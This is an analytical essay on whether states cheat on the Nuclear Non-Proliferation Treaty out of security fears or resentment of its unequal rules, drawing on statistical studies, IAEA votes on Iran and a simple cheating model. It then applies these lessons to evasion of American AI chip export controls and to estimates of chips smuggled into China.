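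India had both motives. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. India has refused to sign the NPT since 1968 because it considers the treaty discriminatory. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "Against Nuclear Apartheid" that if the five nuclear-weapon states treated their arsenals as a currency of power, India had no reason to do without nuclear weapons.

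In a letter to President Bill Clinton, which *The New York Times* published that same month, Vajpayee instead emphasised the threat from China, a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped Pakistan. But he hoped to soften Clinton's sanctions, and fear of China was a more promising excuse than resentment of American privileges. India's two arguments also supported each other. India turned down guarantees from the nuclear powers partly because it did not want to depend on those powers, and without an ally it had more reason to fear China. Resentment can therefore make a state less safe by leading it to refuse protection. But India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is a poor model for a member that cheats.

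Brazil also rejected the treaty as unfair, but it had no comparable enemy. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984, expressed the security explanation when he said: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). He had reason to sound harmless, though, because his navy was then secretly working on uranium enrichment, which it later said was for submarine reactors.

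Even before the NPT existed, many governments made giving up nuclear weapons conditional on what their neighbours did. In 1962 the UN secretary-general asked states on what conditions they would give up the right to these weapons. According to Kaplow, most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did the same. The replies are limited evidence of motive because they were public answers to a question about the future, and because reciprocity between neighbours is a kind of fairness as well as a source of safety.

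### Did disarmament make a difference?

If unkept promises of disarmament drove states to cheat, cuts in the large arsenals should have made weapons programmes rarer. *Nonproliferation, Security, and the Future U.S. Nuclear Posture* (2008) finds little sign of such a link after the Cold War. It argues that regional dangers and the strength of America's conventional forces did more than American nuclear policy to drive the spread of nuclear weapons. This finding supports the article's case against a stronger American push for complete disarmament. Also, only a handful of states sought a bomb in that period.

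The record of the 1990s fits either explanation, because threats and grievances were changing at the same time. According to Kaplow, it was the only decade since the start of the nuclear age in which no new country began a weapons programme, and 51 countries joined the NPT. The end of the Cold War had removed some of the threats that had made states want a bomb. The United States and Russia were also cutting their arsenals, which should have eased resentment, but in 1995 the members made the treaty's two-tier structure permanent, which should have increased it.

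### What the statistical studies measured

Statistical studies compare many states over many years, including those that never cheated. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a bomb into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate how likely a state is to reach a stage in a given year if it has not already reached it. States were more likely to proliferate if they faced external threats, lacked a security guarantee from a great power, were at some levels of economic development, or were less integrated into the world economy.

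Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, distinguish starting a weapons programme from possessing a weapon. In their 2007 article using these data, they found that security concerns and technical capacity helped explain which states started a programme, and that NPT members were less likely to start one. They also recorded whether each state was a major or regional power. That could capture a wish for status, but a state's power doesn't show whether it resents the treaty.

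Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) asked whether the NPT itself restrains its members. Because states choose whether to join, they estimated how likely each one was to ratify and compared members with similar non-members, year by year. CSIS reports that the estimated yearly chance of pursuing a bomb was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, nearly six times as high. Of 13 earlier results that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven were mixed or found no significant link.

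This comparison does not show why the remaining members cheat. It also depends on having measured everything that affects both joining the treaty and seeking a bomb, which is difficult because governments hide their interest in weapons. Grievance could be one of the unmeasured factors. If resentful states tend both to stay out of the treaty and to want a bomb, the treaty will look more effective than it is. CSIS reports that unmeasured factors would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the finding.

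Kaplow's study, which covers only NPT members from 1968 to 2010, comes closest to the question of cheating. He tests whether a member is more likely to pursue a bomb when other members have recently done so. He uses logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the others are held constant. The table converts the coefficients from one of his fuller models into these multipliers.

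| Factor | Odds of pursuing a bomb multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One more violator than three years earlier | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Armed conflict with another state in the past five years | 38 | 5 to 290 |
| A rival that has or seeks nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 0.4 to 10 |
| A defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | 11 | 1.3 to 93 |
| One step towards democracy on a 21-point scale | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

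If a state had a 1 percent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year, multiplying the odds by 38 would raise the chance to about 28 percent. The true multiplier could be far smaller or larger, because so few members have had weapons programmes. In a version of the model that leaves out the type of government and covers more cases, recent conflict multiplies the odds by about 14, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

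Two results don't fit the security explanation well. The effect of having a nuclear-armed rival is indistinguishable from zero, although such a rival should be the strongest reason to want a bomb. And states that have a defence pact with a nuclear power, which should reassure them, are more likely to cheat. This is probably because great powers protect the states in most danger, such as South Korea and Taiwan, so having a pact is partly a sign of danger. Singh and Way found less proliferation among states with such guarantees, but their study was not limited to treaty members. The disagreement is a good reason not to read either result as the effect of an alliance alone.

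Kaplow's main finding, that violations seem to lead to more violations, could reflect fear or resentment. A government might cheat because its neighbours' programmes endanger it, or because it feels foolish keeping a promise that others break. In a footnote, he defines reciprocity only as one state's choice depending on another's, not as fairness or kindness. He also leaves the five nuclear-weapon states out of the data and treats their failure to disarm as a separate matter. The link between violations appeared only once about a quarter or more of the members had accepted full inspections, which fits his view that a clean record reassures other states only if inspectors would have caught cheating. His later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), makes the same argument about compliance and again uses Japan as its example.

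The trend may be partly circular. It is the current number of violators minus the number three years earlier, so a state that starts a programme adds one to the measure that is supposed to predict its behaviour, unless the calculation excludes that state. With only nine violators in four decades, a single state can noticeably change the trend.

None of these four studies measures grievance, so they cannot show whether threat matters more. At most, they show that threat matters when grievance is left out of the analysis. Every non-nuclear-weapon state has the same unequal status, so testing the effect of grievance would require a measure that varies between states, such as how often a government complains, which rights suppliers have denied it, or which exemptions its rivals enjoy.

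*Is the NPT unraveling?* uses one possible source, the statements that members make at the treaty's review conferences. Linking these statements to data on weapons programmes could show whether the most vocal critics are the most likely to cheat, but they would still be speeches for an audience. Survey experiments could partly avoid this problem by describing the same treaty to different people, with either equal or unequal rules, and asking whether their country should obey it. But they would measure voters' views, while in Iraq and North Korea one man and his advisers made the decision.

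### Do economic strategies explain more than threats?

Many threatened states never built a bomb, which is the biggest weakness of the security explanation. The political scientist Etel Solingen starts from this problem in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compares East Asia with the Middle East. She argues that the two regions differ because of how their rulers stay in power. In her view, a nuclear programme threatens the supporters of rulers who depend on exports, foreign investment and access to world markets, because it would frighten investors and invite sanctions. Rulers who rely on protected industries, state companies, the armed forces and nationalist feeling lose less by defying the outside world and may gain from it.

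This argument fits several of the cases well. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through trade and ended up without nuclear weapons, while North Korea, Iraq and Libya traded mainly in raw materials or hardly at all. Egypt began opening its economy in the 1970s and ratified the NPT in 1981. Singh and Way's finding on economic integration is also consistent with the argument. Resentment plays a political role in this account, though it is about much more than the NPT. Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quote a description of nationalist coalitions that "thrive on popular resentment" of economic policies they see as imposed from abroad and of "Western" rules. They add that such groups might choose the bomb as a path to self-reliance when they face a real or imagined threat.

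Solingen's argument faces good objections. Park was building an export economy when he started South Korea's weapons programme, so his strategy did not stop him from wanting a bomb. It may only have made him easier to pressure. India tested in 1998, seven years after it began opening its economy. Causation may also run the other way, since war and sanctions cut a country off from world markets whatever its rulers prefer. Iraq's isolation in the 1990s resulted from its invasion of Kuwait and came after most of its nuclear work. The trading states of East Asia also had American protection, which helped both their security and their exports, so it is hard to tell whether security or trade mattered more.

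Solingen's argument explains why states respond differently to similar threats more convincingly than it explains why they become interested in a bomb. If she is right, the prospect of trade should restrain some threatened rulers but do little to restrain one who relies on oil revenue and a loyal army. Libya is a partial exception, because Gaddafi had oil and still wanted sanctions lifted badly enough to bargain.

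### Leaders who are both afraid and proud

Jacques Hymans gives feelings about national status a more direct role. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that the consequences of seeking a bomb are so uncertain that few leaders want to do it, even in dangerous places. Those who do tend to be what he calls oppositional nationalists. They see their nation as locked in conflict with a particular enemy, which produces fear, and as that enemy's equal or superior, which produces pride. Fear makes a bomb seem urgent, and pride makes them confident that their nation can build and handle one. Hymans analysed speeches by heads of government in France, Australia, Argentina and India to identify such leaders.

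India is one of his better examples. The Chinese threat had existed since the early 1960s, and governments of different parties had kept the ability to make a bomb without openly building an arsenal. Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party combined fear of Pakistan with great confidence in India, ordered the 1998 tests within weeks of taking office. A change of leader explains that timing better than a slowly changing threat. But an earlier government had prepared a test in 1995 and held back after American satellites detected the preparations, so Vajpayee's kind of nationalists were not the only ones who wanted to test.

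Argentine diplomats called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Argentina stayed out of the treaty until 1995 and built its own enrichment plant. Hymans argues that its leaders were proud but did not see Brazil as a mortal enemy, and that they wanted technical independence and never decided to seek a bomb. If so, Argentina resented the unequal rules and had the means to defy them, but still did not want nuclear weapons.

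The data used in the statistical studies classify Argentina differently. Kaplow, following Jo and Gartzke's list with some additions, counts both Argentina and Brazil among the states that had weapons programmes. If that is correct, two of the most resentful critics of the treaty sought a bomb without facing a grave threat, and the fairness explanation looks much stronger. The dispute is over whether an enrichment plant proves that a state had a weapons programme. Neither country was an NPT member at the time, so even if both sought a bomb, they are not examples of a member cheating because of a grievance.

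Critics can also object that Hymans studies only a few leaders and infers their emotions from public speeches. Leaders of democracies and military governments have reason to speak differently, and a leader who has already decided to build a bomb may start talking about enemies and national greatness to justify it. The method would be even harder to apply to a closed state such as North Korea.

The pride that Hymans describes differs from a fairness grievance, because an oppositional nationalist compares his country with its enemy and may not care how the treaty treats anyone else. Saddam Hussein's demand for any weapon the Arabs' enemy possessed fits this description closely.

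## Does unfairness weaken the treaty in other ways?

Unfairness probably weakens the NPT in other ways, but only modestly. Governments that consider the treaty unfair have resisted stronger inspections and new penalties for withdrawal, measures that would make cheating harder or riskier. There is less evidence that resentment leads governments to protect known violators. Russia and China have done the most to shield Iran from punishment, although the treaty's two-tier structure favours them, and other governments' votes on Iran seem to depend on alliances and trade at least as much as on grievances.

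### Direct and indirect links

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected the arguments for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. He summarized his conclusions in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. The link could be direct, meaning that something the nuclear-weapon states do leads another country to seek a bomb. It could also be indirect, if their failure to disarm leads other treaty members to stop helping with enforcement, which makes it easier for another country to cheat.

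The government that resents the treaty can therefore be different from the one that cheats. Saddam Hussein's apparent indifference to the treaty's fairness is evidence against a direct link between resentment and cheating in Iraq's case, but it does not show whether the resentment of governments such as Egypt's or Brazil's made Iraq's cheating easier.

Knopf groups the arguments under five factors. Most of the illustrations in the table come from the cases already described.

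| Factor | How slow disarmament could matter | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A nuclear-weapon state may itself be the threat, as China was to India | Many governments worry more about a regional rival |
| Institutions and bargaining | Members that feel cheated refuse to take on new duties | They still benefit if their neighbours have no bomb |
| Norms | Large arsenals suggest that it is acceptable to have nuclear weapons | Most members have kept their promise anyway |
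| Domestic politics | A pro-bomb faction can cite broken promises | The faction may have better arguments, such as a recent attack |
| Psychology | Unequal treatment makes officials angry enough to refuse co-operation | A leader preoccupied with one enemy may ignore distant arsenals |

Knopf thinks norms and psychology together provide the strongest reason to expect a link. Research shows people react emotionally when someone breaks a bargain with them. Some governments might therefore refuse to help enforce the NPT even though they do not want other countries to get nuclear weapons.

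Knopf also argues that some link probably exists because no argument against it holds in every case. That is reasonable, but the effect could still be too small to change any government's decision. He himself expects the benefits of disarmament to be modest.

Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, argued at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in August 2012 that disarmament could even make proliferation worse if it left America's allies feeling unprotected (*Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013). He said the countries most likely to build a bomb had traditionally been rich and advanced, and that American nuclear weapons had persuaded them not to. Knopf replies in the policy brief that allies judge American promises mainly by the quality of the relationship, defence co-operation and consultation, and less by the size of the arsenal.

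### Does disarmament buy co-operation?

Tannenwald argues that members which support the NPT have withheld help because they see new duties as unfair, not because they see them as ineffective. Her examples are stronger safeguards, tougher rules on withdrawal, and proposals for countries to share fuel plants instead of building their own. She also says that resentment makes it harder for the nuclear-weapon states to get others to care about violations by Iran and North Korea.

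Much of her evidence is what diplomats said. A Brazilian delegate told a preparatory meeting for a review conference that members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes of state. Egypt also acted on its complaint. When the promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction did not take place, its delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting. Its ambassador said that Egypt could not keep attending meetings and agreeing on outcomes that nobody carried out. Here a broken promise clearly led a state to stop co-operating, though in a meeting rather than with inspections.

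Christopher Ford, who has held several American government posts on non-proliferation, doubts that disarmament would win much help against proliferation. In *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"* (Ford, 2009), he identifies two assumptions behind the opposing view. The first is that the nuclear-weapon states, above all the United States, lack credibility on disarmament. The second is that other governments would do much more to stop proliferation if these states gained that credibility.

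Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, tested the second assumption against President Barack Obama's first two years in office. In April 2009 Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later, Ford found that the commitment had achieved little. The 2010 review conference had produced a final document, but it did not mention the dispute over Iran. New sanctions on Iran were more impressive, but he credited them to Iran's own conduct, including its secret enrichment plant near Qom and its rejection of a fuel deal in October 2009. He also doubted that talk of abolition had won over Russia and China, since neither seemed to want abolition.

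This is good evidence that a speech was not enough, but weaker evidence about disarmament, because Ford himself says American nuclear policy changed little. The United States signed a treaty with Russia for small reductions, but it kept modernising its weapons and refused to rule out using them first. Eighteen months was also a short time to overcome decades of distrust.

Ford expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because believers can always say that the United States should have disarmed further. He recalls senior diplomats from Brazil and South Africa telling him that earlier cuts had not helped because Washington had made them for the wrong reasons. That standard does sound impossible to meet, but Knopf's brief offers a version of the argument that evidence could disprove. He says non-nuclear-weapon states look for decisions that show a willingness to rely less on nuclear weapons,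 and that American ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests would be one of the clearest. If the United States ratified it and those states still refused stronger inspections, that would be evidence against his argument.

The two sides disagree less than Tannenwald suggests about whether complaints of unfairness are sincere. She quotes Ford's phrase "a cynical rationalization", but in the full sentence, from *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Ford allows that they may also come from "genuine resentment". Ford argues that, morally, fairness hardly matters when the alternative is a greater risk of nuclear war. Even if he is right, that does not answer Tannenwald's claim about how governments behave, since governments can withhold help over a grievance that others consider unimportant.

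### Inspections and withdrawal

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Non-nuclear-weapon states bear most of its burden. According to Tannenwald, the nuclear-weapon states failed to persuade non-aligned members at one review conference to accept stronger inspection measures.

Grievance is a plausible reason for this refusal but probably not the only one. Brazil enriches uranium, so closer inspection would be a greater burden on it than on a country with no nuclear industry. Trade also weakens the pressure to accept the protocol. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, complains that only the United States and Japan insist on it as a condition of nuclear sales, while China, France, Russia and South Korea do not. Three of those four are nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty favors, so their wish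 to sell reactors and fuel is a more likely explanation than grievance.

Proposals to attach consequences to withdrawal provide better evidence of an indirect link. Several governments and Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, made such proposals after North Korea left in 2003, hoping to discourage others from following. Ford describes the main ones.

| Source of proposal | What should happen when a state leaves |
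|---|---|
| United States and South Korea, 2008 | Other countries end nuclear co-operation with it; it returns or eliminates nuclear material it acquired as a member |
| France | It remains answerable for earlier violations |
| Germany | It may use material and technology obtained as a member only for peaceful purposes |
| Luxembourg | Its existing nuclear facilities also remain under safeguards |
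| Goldschmidt, 2020 | The Security Council, under a binding resolution passed in advance, treats its notice as a threat to peace; sensitive plants remain under permanent safeguards |

Almost nothing came of these ideas. In 2009 the Security Council passed Resolution 1887, which encouraged but did not require suppliers to arrange for the return of their exports if a buyer left the treaty.

Ford blames several groups of governments. Iran wanted to be able to leave the treaty with few consequences, and he thinks Saudi Arabia and Turkey might want the same. He accuses Russia and China of tolerating proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that the NPT already bound them permanently while the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. Ford thinks they misread the treaty, but calls their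 view "apparently sincerely felt".

Ford's admission carries some weight because he has no wish to help the fairness argument. He adds that supporters often limited their proposals to states that had already violated the treaty, but the non-aligned members still weren't won over. A government that intends to keep its promise would lose little from a penalty that applies only to violators. Its resistance is therefore hard to explain by self-interest, and resentment is a more likely explanation.

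Changing the withdrawal terms also faces a reasonable legal objection. States joined a treaty that lets them leave, and Ford accepts that changing those terms afterwards would be unfair in a contractual sense. He can imagine a case for leaving if, say, Poland or South Korea lost American protection and faced an overwhelming invasion. Some governments may simply have wanted to keep that option. It is also unclear whether non-aligned support would have changed the outcome, since either Russia or China could have vetoed a binding Security Council resolution.

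Ford's plan doesn't rely on the aggrieved states. He wants like-minded governments to pass laws imposing sanctions on violators that leave the treaty, and to include clauses in nuclear sales contracts that can require buyers to return what they bought. He concedes that this would be less effective than a binding resolution. Resentment among states at the UN can therefore weaken penalties without preventing them.

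### The exemption for India

The American nuclear trade deal with India broke with about thirty years of refusing such trade to countries outside the NPT. Under terms that President George W. Bush agreed to in July 2005, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA safeguards, but it could still make more nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved an exemption for India in September 2008.

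Tannenwald notes that Indian leaders saw the US-India nuclear deal as correcting an injustice, because the NPT had denied India the security and civil nuclear trade that the great powers enjoyed. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more plants under inspection. The United States mainly wanted to expand the market for nuclear exports and strengthen ties with India. But the deal gave India a benefit that treaty members had received in return for giving up the bomb.

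Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. It then blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs, which it could do alone because the talks needed consensus. The exemption clearly led Pakistan to withhold co-operation, though out of fear as well as resentment, since a production ban would have frozen its stock of material at a disadvantage to India's.

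The exemption may also have made suppliers less likely to follow their shared rules. Ford reported in October 2010 that China was apparently going to supply Pakistan with a new reactor, in breach of those rules. China could point out that the group had just made an exception for an American partner. But China was already close to Pakistan and might have sold the reactor anyway.

After India's exemption, a supplier that wanted to refuse a sale could no longer say that the rule applied to everyone. This harm was hard to see, since no state left the NPT because of the exemption and no known weapons programme by a member began in response to it.

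### Votes on Iran

Votes by the IAEA's Board are a more direct test of whether grievances protect violators. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that one of the Board's 35 members could not vote because it had not met its financial obligations.

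China's state news agency, Xinhua, names five of the eight that abstained: Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand. The list is consistent with Tannenwald's explanation, since Brazil and Egypt are persistent critics of the treaty's inequality. Ties to Russia, China and Iran could also explain it, since all five are members or partners of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes those three countries. Tannenwald's explanation fits India less well, because India is outside the NPT and had already received its exemption.

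Earlier votes help separate them. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour in 2006, but twenty years later Russia and China voted against and the other three abstained.

The 2006 referral drew more support than the vote the previous September, probably because Iran had resumed enrichment work in January. If anger about disarmament governed these votes, support should have been low, since the treaty was just as unequal in 2006 and the United States had declined to stand by its earlier disarmament commitments at a review conference only nine months before. This fits Ford's view that a violator's conduct matters more than American promises. Most of the Board's seats rotate, however, so changes by individual countries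 are more informative than the totals.

India's votes are the best evidence that alliances and trade matter. India had refused to join the NPT and had called it discriminatory for almost forty years, yet it helped enforce the treaty by voting against Iran in both 2005 and 2006. Its nuclear deal with the United States was then awaiting approval by Congress, and the American ambassador had warned publicly that the deal would fail there if India did not support the referral.

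Egypt's vote in 2006 fits Tannenwald's argument better. Egypt voted for the resolution, which said that settling the Iranian issue would contribute to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt had wanted that language because it implicitly included Israel. Egypt also depended on American aid, so the wording may not have decided its vote, but the request suggests that a grievance can affect what a government asks for in return for its help.

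By 2026 some governments had a new reason to hesitate. Israel and the United States had bombed sites under IAEA safeguards, and Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that other countries had disrupted inspections and then cited the disruption against Iran. A government could find this unfair without caring much about the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The complaint does not cover the whole case, because the finding of non-compliance concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain before the first attack.

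Abstentions did not stop the referral, but they may not have mattered much. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China could block further action in the Security Council. Before the vote, both had joined Iran in disputing its legal basis, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. Both had backed sanctions against Iran in 2010, when they were already nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty's unequal rules cannot explain why they changed sides. Their worsening relations with the United States are a more likely reason.

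### A simple model of cheating

A small model helps to compare a violator's own grievance with the grievances of the states that might punish it. Suppose that a government cheats when

V + G > q × P

V is the security value of a weapons programme, G is the value to the government of defying an unequal rule, q is the chance of detection, and P is the penalty that other states would impose. All the numbers in the table are invented, so they show how these quantities combine but not how large they really are.

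| Case | V | G | q | P | V + G | q × P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 11 | 9 | Cheats |
| No grievance | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 18 | 10 | 9 | Cheats |
| Wider support for penalties | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 11 | 12 | Complies |
| Stronger inspections | 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 18 | 11 | 11.7 | Complies |
| Smaller threat | 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 9.5 | 9 | Cheats |
| Smaller threat, no grievance | 8.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 18 | 8.5 | 9 | Complies |

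At the starting point, removing the government's grievance does not change its decision, because the security value alone outweighs the expected penalty. Iraq in the 1980s may have been in roughly this position. Wider support for penalties, however, changes the decision. If resentment among other members keeps P at 18 instead of 24, it reduces the expected penalty by 3, which is three times the violator's own G. The treaty's unfairness could then lead a government to cheat even if it did not care about fairness.

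A government's own grievance determines whether it violates the treaty only when the other terms nearly balance, as they do when V is 8.5. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because officials would cite a real threat and historians would find plenty of evidence for it, even though the government would have complied if it had not also resented the rules.

The expected penalty for cheating is the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment, P. If vetoes and trade interests reduced P to 10, a government with V + G of 11 would cheat even if inspectors were certain to catch it. Better inspections do little to deter a violator that expects powerful states to protect it. Severe penalties are also weak deterrents if inspectors are unlikely to find anything, so resistance to the Additional Protocol could matter as much as a lost vote.

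The model's main weakness is that it treats V and P as independent. Punishment can make a government feel more threatened and so increase the value it places on a bomb. In the third case, raising P to 24 produces compliance only if V rises by no more than 1. If sanctions and threats raise V from 10 to 12, the left side becomes 13 and the government cheats.

Iran's recent history shows how this might happen. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant. According to Mint, the war of February 2026 also began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing does not prove that the IAEA's findings caused the attacks, since operations of that size take more than a day to prepare. But Iran's envoy cited the June attack as proof of a hidden agenda, and officials who believe that will see a critical vote as a warning of attack.

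A penalty also deters only if a government can avoid it by complying. If Iran's leaders expect an attack whatever they do, the attack adds to V but not to P. On 4 September 2026, five days before the vote, President Donald Trump said the United States might soon hit a fortified site near Natanz. Three days later, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told Iran that admitting inspectors would have "positive repercussions". Grossi said Iran had told him it would not co-operate until the wider political negotiations produced an agreement, which suggests that it did not expect inspections alone to make it safer.

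## What does the nuclear record imply for cheating on limits on AI compute?

The nuclear record suggests that governments afraid of a rival will try to get around limits on compute, while those that only resent the limits will usually complain and comply. But most of the people prosecutors have accused of evading American chip controls were sellers who stood to profit, and the nuclear cases are of little use in predicting what such sellers will do. Compute is also worth far more to a civilian economy than a bomb is, so exclusion hurts more. A government that feels wronged may therefore do less to stop smuggling, even if it never cheats itself.

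### American controls and proposed treaties

The main limits on compute in late 2026 are export controls, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS has tightened the controls in stages since October 2022. The aim is to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the compute they need for the most advanced AI models.

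In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other states under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Industry and American partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The protests may not have caused that decision, since the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's rule.

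The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, when it issued a replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick released in 2022, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the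 sale.

Chinese companies can still buy some advanced chips directly. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, while companies applied to sell 3.4 million. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as allegedly linked to China's military. It is unclear how many chips arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. IFP (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the January rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make itself that year.

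Governments have not agreed on any binding international limit on compute, though researchers have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (individual calculations), about a quarter of its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together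 cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

This draft treats states more equally than the NPT does, because the ban would apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else. But states would have a less equal say in decisions, since an executive council, initially just those two countries, would govern the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in changing it. A government outside the council would have a complaint much like the one about the five nuclear-weapon states' veto over amendments to the NPT. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

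### Breaking a supplier's rule

Iraq, Libya and Iran broke promises their own governments had made, whereas a Chinese company that obtains a restricted chip breaks an American rule that China never accepted. Selling such chips inside China is not illegal. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade them. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are addressed to exporters rather than to the countries that are refused exports.

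Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of motive for AI compute than it was for nuclear weapons. A state that hid centrifuges from the IAEA was deceiving inspectors it had agreed to admit. A buyer of smuggled chips may keep quiet only to protect the seller from American prosecutors, and its government may know nothing about the purchase.

Even the supplier's rule has been unclear. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that since 2023, Chinese companies have been barred from buying the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent time on them in other countries. BIS now says its October 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable". The dispute affects any count of evasion, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that Chinese-made chips and rented foreign compute supply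 most of the country's total. If BIS is right, a good part of the rented share was illegal under American law. Members of a future treaty would have to settle such definitions beforehand, which the IAEA never managed to do for "non-compliance".

### How many chips reached China?

The estimates below cover chips smuggled into China in violation of US export controls and exclude rented compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

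| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

All three sets of figures appear in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central figure equals about a third of the compute inside China, or about a quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk calculates when it includes rented compute. The estimates are close but not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

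The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of it. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. One is the American prosecution of people at the server maker Super Micro. The other rests on Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. Most of the allegations are unproven. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China.

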